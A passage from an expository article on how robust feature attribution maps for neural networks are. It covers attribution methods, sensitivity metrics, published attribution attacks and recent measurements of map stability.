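# Robustness of feature attributions for deep networks: what it should measure and how it is evaluated

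## What attribution maps are and how their robustness is tested

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a neural network's prediction. In a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and researchers draw the scores as a heat map over the picture, called an attribution map or saliency map. The parts of a sentence are words, and those of a loan application are entries such as income or age. The robustness of an attribution is how little the map changes between inputs that count as similar.

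Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that an imperceptible change to an image can substantially alter its attribution map without changing the predicted class. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. The attribution method may be at fault, the maps may accurately reflect a difference in how the network behaves on the two images, or the metric used to compare the maps may make a small change look large.

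### From a network to a map

An image classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit, and a final softmax step turns the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods explain a single number, most often the logit of the predicted class. Here $f(x)$ is that number for the input $x$, $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature of $x$, and $\phi_i(x)$ is the score that a method gives to that feature.

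The oldest and cheapest map for deep networks is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each feature changes by a tiny amount:

$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Many researchers take the absolute values of the attribution scores, because a feature with a large negative score also has a strong influence. Ghorbani and colleagues also divide each score by the sum of all the scores, so that only the relative importance of features counts.

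The gradient can mislead because it describes the network at only one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single feature, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore zero, even though only this feature could have produced the output.

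Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i(x)=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, multiplying the gradient by the input gives $w_i x_i$, exactly the term that feature $i$ adds to the sum. But the multiplication can also hide features the network depends on. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If 0 encodes black, every pixel of the ball scores zero, however much the network depends on it.

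Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of features, such as an all-black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the one-feature network above, with baseline 0, the feature at $x=2$ now scores 1, which is the whole output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral.

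SmoothGrad averages the gradients at $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues had changed a photograph in small steps into a copy that looked identical to the human eye. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply from step to step. They suspected that much of the speckle in gradient maps comes from these local swings, which averaging removes. The maps were clearest with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference.

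Four other methods recur in the literature on robustness. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network to the features. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the input. LIME randomly switches off parts of the input, records the outputs, and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added.

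LIME and SHAP both need a way to "remove" a feature, since most networks cannot run on an incomplete input. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish common ways of replacing the removed features: with a fixed baseline value, with values drawn from the data regardless of the remaining features, or with values drawn from data that match the remaining features.

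### Uses, and the lack of a correct map

Ghorbani and colleagues motivate their work with examples from medicine and lending. A doctor whose software classifies a tissue sample as malignant may want to know which region led to that result, and may use it to choose where to take a biopsy. A lender and a rejected borrower may likewise want to know what led to a credit score. Developers use attribution maps to find bugs, such as a network that relies on a watermark on an X-ray instead of the lung, and scientists use them to look for patterns that a network has found in their data. Some laws also require explanations of automated decisions; *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) cites the European Union's data protection regulation.

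It would help in all these uses to know whether a map is right, but usually nobody can tell. Suppose a map for a butterfly photograph highlights the leaf on which the butterfly sits. The method may be wrong, or the network may really use the leaf as a clue. Measuring how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the butterfly does not settle this, because the network may have relied on something outside the box. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of distinguished errors of the network from errors of the method. Researchers can, however, check maps in artificial set-ups, where they plant a known shortcut in the training data and confirm that the network uses it.

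The methods also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also shows that the same method can give two different but correct maps for the same network and input when the baseline changes. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, Integrated Gradients with the baseline $(0,0)$ splits the credit evenly, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. With the baseline $(1,0)$, only the second feature changes, so it gets all the credit and the map is $(0,1)$.

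Much of the appeal of robustness as a test is that it doesn't require knowing what the correct attribution map would be. It requires only two maps and a way to compare them.

### The two steps of a test

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Robustness* that existing tests have the same form. The tester finds inputs similar to the one under study, then compares the maps. Most disputes over robustness are about how to choose the inputs or how to compare the maps.

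The first step needs a measure of closeness between inputs. Two are standard:

$$\|x-\tilde x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\tilde x_i)^2},\qquad \|x-\tilde x\|_\infty=\max_i|x_i-\tilde x_i|$$

The $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single feature. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the distance used. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, shifting all of them by 1/255 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of about 0.004 and an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.5, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures.

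The set of inputs that a test treats as similar is its neighbourhood. Ghorbani and colleagues admit any image within a fixed $\ell_\infty$ distance of the original, provided that the network predicts the same class, and then search for the one whose map differs most, a procedure known as an attribution attack. Others draw random noise. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) measures stability as the size of the difference between the map of an image and the map of a noisy copy. A further option, which Kiourti and colleagues describe, is to use training examples that lie near the input and fall in the same predicted class. Yeh and colleagues, whose measure Sarpong and Commey include in their survey, take the largest change in the map anywhere within a radius $r$:

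$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\sup_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le r}\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|$$

That formula contains no condition on the predicted class. It also measures the worst case, so its value is never lower than an average over random noise in the same neighbourhood. A method can therefore look fragile in one study and fairly stable in another without the results conflicting.

For the second step, testers can apply the $\ell_2$ distance again, this time to the two lists of scores. They often prefer measures that look only at the order of the features, because a user of a map mostly wants to know which features matter most. The top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that two maps have in common:

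$$\frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(\tilde x)|}{k}$$

where $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the highest scores at $x$. Ghorbani and colleagues used $k=1000$ for photographs, so a value of 0.3 means that 300 of the top thousand pixels stayed in the top thousand.

Rank correlation takes in all the features. Spearman's version replaces each score by its rank and computes the correlation between the two lists of ranks. With $n$ features, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, it equals

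$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A Spearman correlation of 1 means that both maps rank the features in the same order, 0 means that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's $\tau$ has the same range. Each pair of features scores +1 if both maps put it in the same order and −1 if they do not, and $\tau$ is the average of these scores. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), a study of text classifiers, sets negative Spearman values to zero before averaging, so a reversed ranking counts the same as an unrelated one.

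### Robust predictions, robust maps and faithful maps

Attributional robustness is distinct from adversarial robustness, which is the degree to which the predicted class withstands small input changes chosen to alter it. In the medical example of Ghorbani and colleagues, a network classifies two nearly identical tissue images as malignant. The prediction is stable across that pair, but the attribution is not if the map highlights a different region of the tissue in each image.

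Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately a map reflects what the network relied on. Researchers often estimate it by removing high-scored features and measuring how far the output falls. Faithfulness concerns one map and one network, whereas attributional robustness always involves at least two maps. The two concepts are still related. Jyoti and colleagues describe stable explanations as ones that vary little between similar inputs unless the network's prediction changes drastically, and this exception implies that a map should reflect the network's behavior.

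The term "sensitivity" has two meanings in this literature. Many authors use it for the opposite of attributional robustness, so low sensitivity is good. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a property that attributions should have. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The gradient violates this rule in the one-feature network above.

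### An example: the larger of two numbers

As a toy example, suppose a network returns the larger of its two inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. Many image classifiers use this operation in their pooling layers. The inputs $a=(1,\,0.99)$ and $b=(0.99,\,1)$ are 0.014 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, and the output is 1 at both.

| Method | Map at $a$ | Map at $b$ | $\ell_2$ distance between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
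| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.1$, many copies | (0.528, 0.472) | (0.472, 0.528) | 0.08 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.014 |

At $a$ the first number is larger, so a tiny change to it changes the output by the same amount, and a tiny change to the second has no effect. The gradient is therefore $(1,0)$. Integrated Gradients follows the line of points $(\alpha,\,0.99\alpha)$ from the baseline to $a$. The first number is larger at every point after the start, so the gradient is $(1,0)$ at each of them and the first feature receives all the attribution. At $b$ the second number is larger, so the gradient is $(0,1)$ and the second feature receives all the attribution.

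The Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature of $a$ raises the output from 0 to 1 when it is added first and from 0.99 to 1 when it is added second, so its score is the average of 1 and 0.01, which is 0.505. The second feature adds 0.99 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, for an average of 0.495. SmoothGrad falls in between, and where exactly depends on the noise. With $\sigma=0.001$, almost no noisy copy of $a$ crosses the line where the two features are equal, and the map is again $(1,0)$.

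A theorem by Lin and colleagues explains why the Shapley values moved so little. If a network's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance its input moves, a condition called Lipschitz continuity, and removed features are set to a baseline, then the Shapley map cannot move by more than $2\sqrt d\,L$ times that distance, where $d$ is the number of features. Here $L=1$ and $d=2$, so the limit is 0.04, well above the actual movement of 0.014. For gradient-based maps, the guarantee also requires the *gradient* to change gradually, but the gradient of the maximum jumps where the two numbers are equal. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, proved that Integrated Gradients is Lipschitz continuous when the gradient is, and that it may not be when the network contains ReLU or maximum operations. Sarpong and Commey's table of properties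 lists Integrated Gradients as continuous in the input, which is true for smooth networks but not for this one.

None of the maps is wrong. The gradient identifies the number to which the output responds at that point. Integrated Gradients divides the rise in output as both numbers grow in proportion from zero, and the Shapley values average each number's contribution over the orders in which the numbers can be added. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar disagreement for the smaller of two numbers. At the input $(1,3)$, their own method gives all the credit to the first feature, while the Shapley rule gives half to each. They called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Lundberg and Lee instead asked 52 people how to divide five dollars that three men earned because their best quiz score was five. The men had scored five, four and zero. The answers agreed much better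 with the Shapley division of three dollars, two dollars and nothing than with the division by DeepLIFT or LIME. This is evidence about how people share credit for a maximum, but it doesn't establish which map a developer needs when debugging a network.

The choice of metric matters even in this small example. The Shapley map moves a hundred times less than the gradient map in $\ell_2$ distance, but its two nearly equal scores still swap order, so both methods have a top-1 intersection of zero and a Spearman correlation of −1.

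## The view that an explanation should not change when the input barely does

Much of the research on attributional robustness starts from the requirement that two nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical attribution maps if the network gives the same answer for both. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, gave two reasons for it. People usually take an explanation to cover more than one exact input, so it should stay roughly constant for similar inputs. Anyone who uses the explanation to predict how the network will respond to a small change also needs scores that still hold after the change.

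### Why small changes should not matter

A biopsy removes one small piece of tissue, so when a doctor uses an attribution map to choose the site, the map determines what the laboratory examines. If sensor noise alone can move the highlighted region, the doctor has no basis for preferring one site over another. Ghorbani and colleagues add that a doctor may then look for the highlighted feature in other patients, which would repeat the error.

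A rejected borrower has the clearest need to predict the effect of a change. Suppose a lender's software attributes the refusal mainly to existing debt, and the borrower spends a year paying it down. The next application will differ from the first, so the explanation was useful only if debt was also the main obstacle for slightly different applications. If fifty euros more in monthly income would have made length of employment the main reason, the explanation was a poor guide to what to change.

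An adversary can also exploit an unstable map. Someone who can add imperceptible noise to a scan could draw the doctor's attention away from the relevant tissue, or towards a region they choose. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that such an attack may be especially hard to detect, because the predicted label stays the same.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, base the requirement on a principle from the philosophy of science that an explanation should vary in proportion to changes in what it explains. There is therefore least reason for an attribution map to change when the network's output stays the same. This argument assumes that the map explains the output. Someone who wants to know how the network arrived at the output may find a real difference between two inputs even when their outputs are equal.

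Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered a related difficulty, a network that is itself unstable. Their example is an image classifier that relies on the object and, for some images, on background noise too. They saw no absolute answer to whether the map should include the noisy pixels. A developer looking for bugs probably wants to see them, but a scientist studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the network uses consistently. They argued that the scientist's explanation may have to be more robust than the network.

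### Measures of sensitivity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure how far the map moves relative to how far the input moves. Their local Lipschitz ratio is the largest value of this quotient near the input:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\tilde x\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2}{\|x-\tilde x\|_2}$$

The neighbourhood $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the input. The experiments replaced it with a box, which is easier to search, and set $\varepsilon=0.1$. Methods such as LIME provide no gradient to guide the search, so the experiments used Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial point based on earlier results. The search used 200 trials per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run.

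They also defined a version whose neighbourhood contains only test-set examples within $\varepsilon$ of the input. This version suits categorical data, such as the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, where adding 0.01 to an entry has no meaning. They described the changes they had in mind as too small to affect the prediction much, but neither formula requires the prediction to stay the same.

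Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division: their maximum sensitivity, the $\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}$ given earlier, records only how far the map moves. The two measures are related by

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)\le r\,\hat L(x)$$

when both use the same neighbourhood. Yeh and colleagues preferred their own because the Lipschitz ratio can be infinite for gradient maps of ReLU networks, while maximum sensitivity is finite whenever the scores are bounded. Testers can estimate it by sampling inputs at random and keeping the largest change, though such an estimate can only fall short of the true maximum.

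The network $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ shows how the Lipschitz ratio and maximum sensitivity differ. At the input $(1,\,0.99)$, the nearest point where the gradient flips from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ is about 0.007 away. The gradient changes by 1.41 there, so the Lipschitz ratio is 200. As the input approaches the line $x_1=x_2$, this change stays the same but the distance shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit, while maximum sensitivity with $r=0.1$ stays at 1.41. For Shapley values with baseline zero, the Lipschitz ratio is about 1.14 and the maximum sensitivity is about 0.11.

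Bhatt and colleagues define both a maximum and an average sensitivity, over a narrower neighbourhood:

$$\mathcal N_r(x)=\{z\in\mathcal D:\ \rho(x,z)\le r,\ f(x)=f(z)\}$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a dataset and $\rho$ a distance between inputs. Maximum sensitivity is the largest distance $D$ between the map at $x$ and the maps of these neighbours. Average sensitivity weights the neighbours by a probability distribution $P_x$ centred on $x$:

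$$\mu_A(x)=\int_{\mathcal N_r(x)}D\big(\phi(x),\phi(z)\big)\,P_x(z)\,dz$$

Two different photographs almost never produce identical logits, so for images the condition $f(x)=f(z)$ is practical only when $f$ returns the predicted class. The dataset may also have no other photograph within a small radius of a given one.

| Measure | Inputs in the neighbourhood | Condition on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
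| Local Lipschitz ratio, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Every point in a ball or box, or test examples within $\varepsilon$ | None in the formula |
| Maximum sensitivity, Yeh and colleagues | Every point within $r$ | None |
| Maximum and average sensitivity, Bhatt and colleagues | Data points within $r$ | Same output |
| Attribution attack, Ghorbani and colleagues | Every image within $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_\infty$ distance | Same predicted class |

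Maximum sensitivity cannot be the only standard for a good map because, as Yeh and colleagues note, a method that returned the same map for every input would score zero, the best possible value.

Most methods did poorly in the first results with these measures. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit, the classifier's probability barely changed, but the maps changed considerably, and LIME's changed dramatically. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, their search found a copy that looks almost the same. The network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one image and 0.7307 for the other, but the gradient maps were very different.

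They concluded that methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, are less stable than gradient methods. This does not necessarily contradict the limit that Lin and colleagues proved on how much Shapley values can move, because that limit requires a network whose output changes gradually. Many of the experiments with LIME and SHAP explained random forests, whose output jumps at thresholds. LIME and SHAP also usually estimate their scores from random samples, so two runs on the same input can differ, which may account for part of the measured instability.

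Yeh and colleagues found smaller differences between methods. On ImageNet photographs, the average maximum sensitivity was 1.16 for the gradient multiplied by the input and 0.93 for Integrated Gradients. On handwritten digits, it was 0.56 for the gradient multiplied by the input, 0.47 for Integrated Gradients and 0.35 for SHAP.

### The attack of Ghorbani, Abid and Zou

Random trials are unlikely to find the worst case in an image with 150,000 colour values. Ghorbani and colleagues search for it with the network's own derivatives. They look for the change $\delta$ that solves

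$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(\phi(x),\phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad \mathrm{class}(x+\delta)=\mathrm{class}(x)$$

where $\phi$ is the normalised map. The function $D$ measures how different the two maps are, and its form depends on what the attacker wants:

- The top-$k$ attack lowers the scores of the features that mattered most at the start. If $B$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored features of $x$, then $D=-\sum_{i\in B}\phi_i(\tilde x)$.
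- The mass-center attack moves the highlighted area across the picture. $D$ is the distance $\|C(\tilde x)-C(x)\|_2$, where $C$ is the average pixel position weighted by score. The authors chose it because the centre of a map often captures the user's attention.
- The targeted attack raises the scores inside a region $A$ that the attacker picks in advance, so $D=\sum_{i\in A}\phi_i(\tilde x)$.

The search then runs as follows:

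1. Start from the original image and compute its map.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels. Its sign gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the maps more different.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then discard every image along the way that the network assigns to another class, and return the remaining one with the largest $D$.

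The search used 300 repetitions with $\alpha=0.5$. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon=8$, a pixel can reach its limit in 16 steps, and the rest of the search tries other combinations inside the box. The search applies the condition on the predicted class only in the last step, so the earlier steps do not steer away from a change of class.

Step 2 fails on an ordinary ReLU network. The map contains first derivatives of the network, so the gradient of $D$ requires second derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so on each piece the first derivative is constant and the second is zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a slightly different image lies on a piece with a completely different gradient.

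The authors therefore replace ReLU with softplus, $\log(1+e^{z})$, when they compute the direction. Softplus closely follows ReLU away from zero but bends smoothly near it. Its second derivative is 0.25 at zero and positive everywhere, so the direction reflects bends that the input has not yet reached. The images found this way also change the maps of the original ReLU network.

The network that returns the larger of two numbers gives a simple example of this step. At $(1,\,0.99)$ the gradient map is $(1,0)$, and it stays the same for any sufficiently small change, so an attacker can't use it to tell which way to move the input to lower the first score. With a smoothed maximum, the first feature's score is slightly below 1, and it falls when the first number decreases or the second increases. With $\alpha=0.005$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, one step leads to $(0.995,\,0.995)$ and the next to $(0.99,\,1)$,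 where the original network's gradient map is $(0,1)$ and its output is still 1.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attack on the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, using 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. For comparison, they also tested random sign noise, which shifts each pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random. At $\varepsilon=8$, the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after adding this noise overlapped by less than 30 per cent on average for all three methods. Most of the top pixels were therefore new, though the overlap was still above the roughly 2 per cent expected from two unrelated maps of about 50,000 pixels.

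The top-$k$ and mass-center attacks were far more effective than noise, and about as effective as each other when measured by top-1,000 intersection and rank correlation. The mass-center attack produced the most visible changes. One targeted attack moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, and the network still predicted "trailer truck". The attacks also did not significantly change the network's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack, which is consistent with the slightly lower sensitivity that Yeh and colleagues measured for it. The small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the ImageNet photographs.

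The result for random noise matters to the doctor and the borrower because it shows that a map can change without an adversary. But the noise mostly altered small patches and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. It is therefore less of a problem for a doctor who looks at the whole highlighted region than for a user who reads the scores of single pixels, and some critics say the top-$k$ intersection exaggerates such changes. The deliberate attacks moved whole regions, so they support the view more strongly, although the paper that reported them attributed the change to the network rather than to broken methods.

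### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of networks and data that the early studies did not cover confirm that small changes to an input can substantially alter an attribution map. They do not give a single figure for how fragile maps are, because each study uses its own perturbations and metric.

The largest new comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), concerns vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly combine information between them. It applies 13 attribution methods to eight pretrained networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and estimates maximum sensitivity from three perturbed copies of each image, without an attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) uses an attack, on networks trained for the study on Imagenette, a ten-class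 selection from ImageNet. It scales the maps for the original and attacked images to length 1 and reports the distance between them, minus a very small penalty for changes in the network's log-probabilities. A value of 0 means no change in direction and 2 means complete reversal.

The table gives the average sensitivities for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16). The two studies scale the maps differently, so only values from the same study are comparable. Grad-CAM, the last method, weights the activation patterns of a late layer by their gradients and produces a coarse map.

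| Method | ResNet-50, Nishankar and colleagues | ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues | ResNet-50, Mehrpanah and colleagues | ViT-B/16, Mehrpanah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.91 | 3.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The two studies contradict each other about transformers. In the first, the transformer's gradient map is more than three times as sensitive as the convolutional network's. In the second, it is less than a fifth as sensitive. The transformer's value of 0.11 corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees between the maps before and after the perturbation, and the convolutional network's 0.61 to about 36 degrees. The studies differ in training, data, perturbation and scaling, and neither isolates the cause.

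Other results from Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that gradient sensitivity does not depend on architecture alone. On STL10, a dataset with few labelled images, it was 0.69 for a small transformer and 0.27 for a convolutional network, the reverse of the order on Imagenette. On Imagenette, a higher learning rate lowered the gradient sensitivity of ResNet-50 from 0.61 to 0.10.

Measured sensitivity depends even on the software used. When Nishankar and colleagues remeasured Grad-CAM on the transformer with their own short implementation and 100 images, the average sensitivity fell from 1.94 to 0.27. Averages can also hide a few extreme cases. For Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher derivatives, the median sensitivity on the transformer was 2.0, the mean was 18.1 and the worst value was 523.

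Integrated Gradients keeps some of its early advantage. Mehrpanah and colleagues found it more stable than the plain gradient on both networks they tested, but Nishankar and colleagues found it slightly less stable on ResNet-50. Ghorbani and colleagues had found DeepLIFT easier to attack than Integrated Gradients, but in the study by Mehrpanah and colleagues, attacks changed both methods' maps by 0.10 on ResNet-50, and DeepLIFT did better on the transformer, at 0.01. These figures may understate the worst case, because random perturbations in a separate test changed the Integrated Gradients maps of the same ResNet-50 by 0.20, twice as much as the attack did. If the random perturbations were no larger than the attack allowed, the attack missed the most damaging changes.

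In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) attacked LIME explanations of text classifications by DistilBERT, a compact language model. Their attack ranks the words of a document by how much the predicted probability changes when each is missing. It then tries replacements with similar meanings and keeps those that change the explanation most without changing the predicted class. In one description of symptoms, it replaced "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked".

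The attack counts as a success when the similarity between the old and new explanations falls below a threshold. On a dataset of symptom descriptions, with a threshold of 50 per cent, the success rate was 100 per cent when similarity was measured by comparing the two ranked lists of words position by position. It was 98 per cent when similarity was the share of words the lists have in common, but only 2 per cent when that share took the words' weights into account. Across all settings, success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Burger and colleagues attributed the near-total success under the strictest measure to LIME's own sampling, with little contribution from the changed words. The experiment therefore shows that word substitutions can change an explanation, but a single success rate is weak evidence of how often they do so in a way that matters to a reader.

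There is less evidence for medical images. *CAMEO* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 3,000 images of skin conditions, each with three slightly noisy copies. It compared the maps using structural similarity, which measures how closely the local patterns of two pictures match and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. The average was 0.758, and 24.8 per cent of the images scored below 0.7, the study's threshold for calling a map unstable. This supports the doctor's worry for a sizeable minority of images, even without an attack. But the images came from the network's training set, and the similarity score does not show whether the highlighted region moved far enough to suggest another biopsy site.

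*Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) measures the correlation between attribution maps for clean and adversarially perturbed medical images. The study's own method, designed to find the changes the classifier is most sensitive to, had the lowest correlation of those tested. By Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's standard, that would make it the least robust. The study instead interprets the low correlation as a sign that the map responds to the perturbation, but cautions that this does not establish faithfulness.

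## The view that a changed explanation can be a true report of the network

Ghorbani and colleagues concluded from their attacks that the network itself was fragile, not that the attribution methods were broken. The gradient at an image measures the network's sensitivity to tiny changes in that image. The gradients at the original and attacked images are both correct, so the method is, as they put it, "doing what it is supposed to do". The maps differ because the network responds to different pixels at the two images.

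The argument is clearest for the gradient, which is by definition a property of the network at one point. It also applies to Integrated Gradients, whose scores are exact integrals of the network's gradient once the user fixes a baseline. It fits LIME less well, because LIME's random sampling can change the map even when the network and the input stay the same.

### Why the gradient changes

In a smooth network, each partial derivative varies with the input. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the derivative for feature $i$ by roughly the sum of its own rates of change, each multiplied by the change in the corresponding feature:

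$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\delta)-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\approx\sum_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,\delta_j$$

The square table $H$ of these second derivatives is called the Hessian, and it describes how the network's output curves around $x$. For all features at once, the formula becomes

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta$$

A linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ has the gradient $w$ at every input, so no perturbation can change its gradient map. Its Integrated Gradients map does change, because feature $i$ scores $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$, where $x'$ is the baseline. But shifting the feature by $\delta_i$ changes its score by $w_i\delta_i$, which is exactly the effect of that shift on the output. A tiny perturbation can therefore rearrange the map only if the network is nonlinear.

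The simplest curved model passes the weighted sum through one non-linear function, $f(x)=g(w\cdot x)$. Its gradient is $g'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and a perturbation changes every score by the same proportion:

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i}=(w\cdot\delta)\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

Ghorbani and colleagues used this formula to explain why images with many pixels are easier to attack. Suppose the attacker shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Then $w\cdot\delta$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ entries are equal in magnitude, that sum is $\sqrt d$, which is about 388 for a photograph with 150,528 colour values and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072. If the attacker chose the signs at random, $w\cdot\delta$ would typically be only about $\varepsilon$. These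 results agree with their experiments, in which CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack and the attacks had a much larger effect than random noise.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives a similar limit for Integrated Gradients in the same one-layer model. If $A$ is the steepest slope of $g$ and $B$ its largest second derivative in absolute value, then

$$\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|\le\Big(A\|w\|+\tfrac12 B\|w\|^2\|x-x'\|\Big)\|\tilde x-x\|$$

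The first term remains even without curvature, as in the linear model. The second grows with the curvature and with the distance between the input and the baseline.

The one-layer model cannot explain the attacks completely, however. When every score grows or shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of the features stays the same. The normalised map that Ghorbani and colleagues attacked would not change at all. For features to gain or lose importance relative to each other, the network needs at least two hidden neurons. Take $f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,g(w_j\cdot x)$, where $w_j$ holds the input weights of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is its weight in the output. The gradient is a mixture of the neurons' weight vectors, and a perturbation changes the proportions of the mixture:

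$$\nabla f=\sum_j v_j\,g'(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j,\qquad H\delta=\sum_j v_j\,g''(w_j\cdot x)\,(w_j\cdot\delta)\,w_j$$

If the weight vectors are orthogonal, the perturbation of a given length that changes the map most points along one neuron's weight vector. It changes that neuron's contribution to the map and leaves the others unchanged. But the output changes fastest along the gradient, which combines contributions from all the neurons. An attacker can therefore find directions that change the map a great deal and the output much less. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the most fragile directions for the map and for the prediction on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal.

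These formulas assume a smooth network. The gradient of a ReLU network changes only in jumps, as in the network that returns the larger of two numbers, and the Hessian at a single point does not capture these jumps. Replacing ReLU with softplus spreads each jump over a small region, which makes the approximation useful again.

### An arbitrary map at almost the same output

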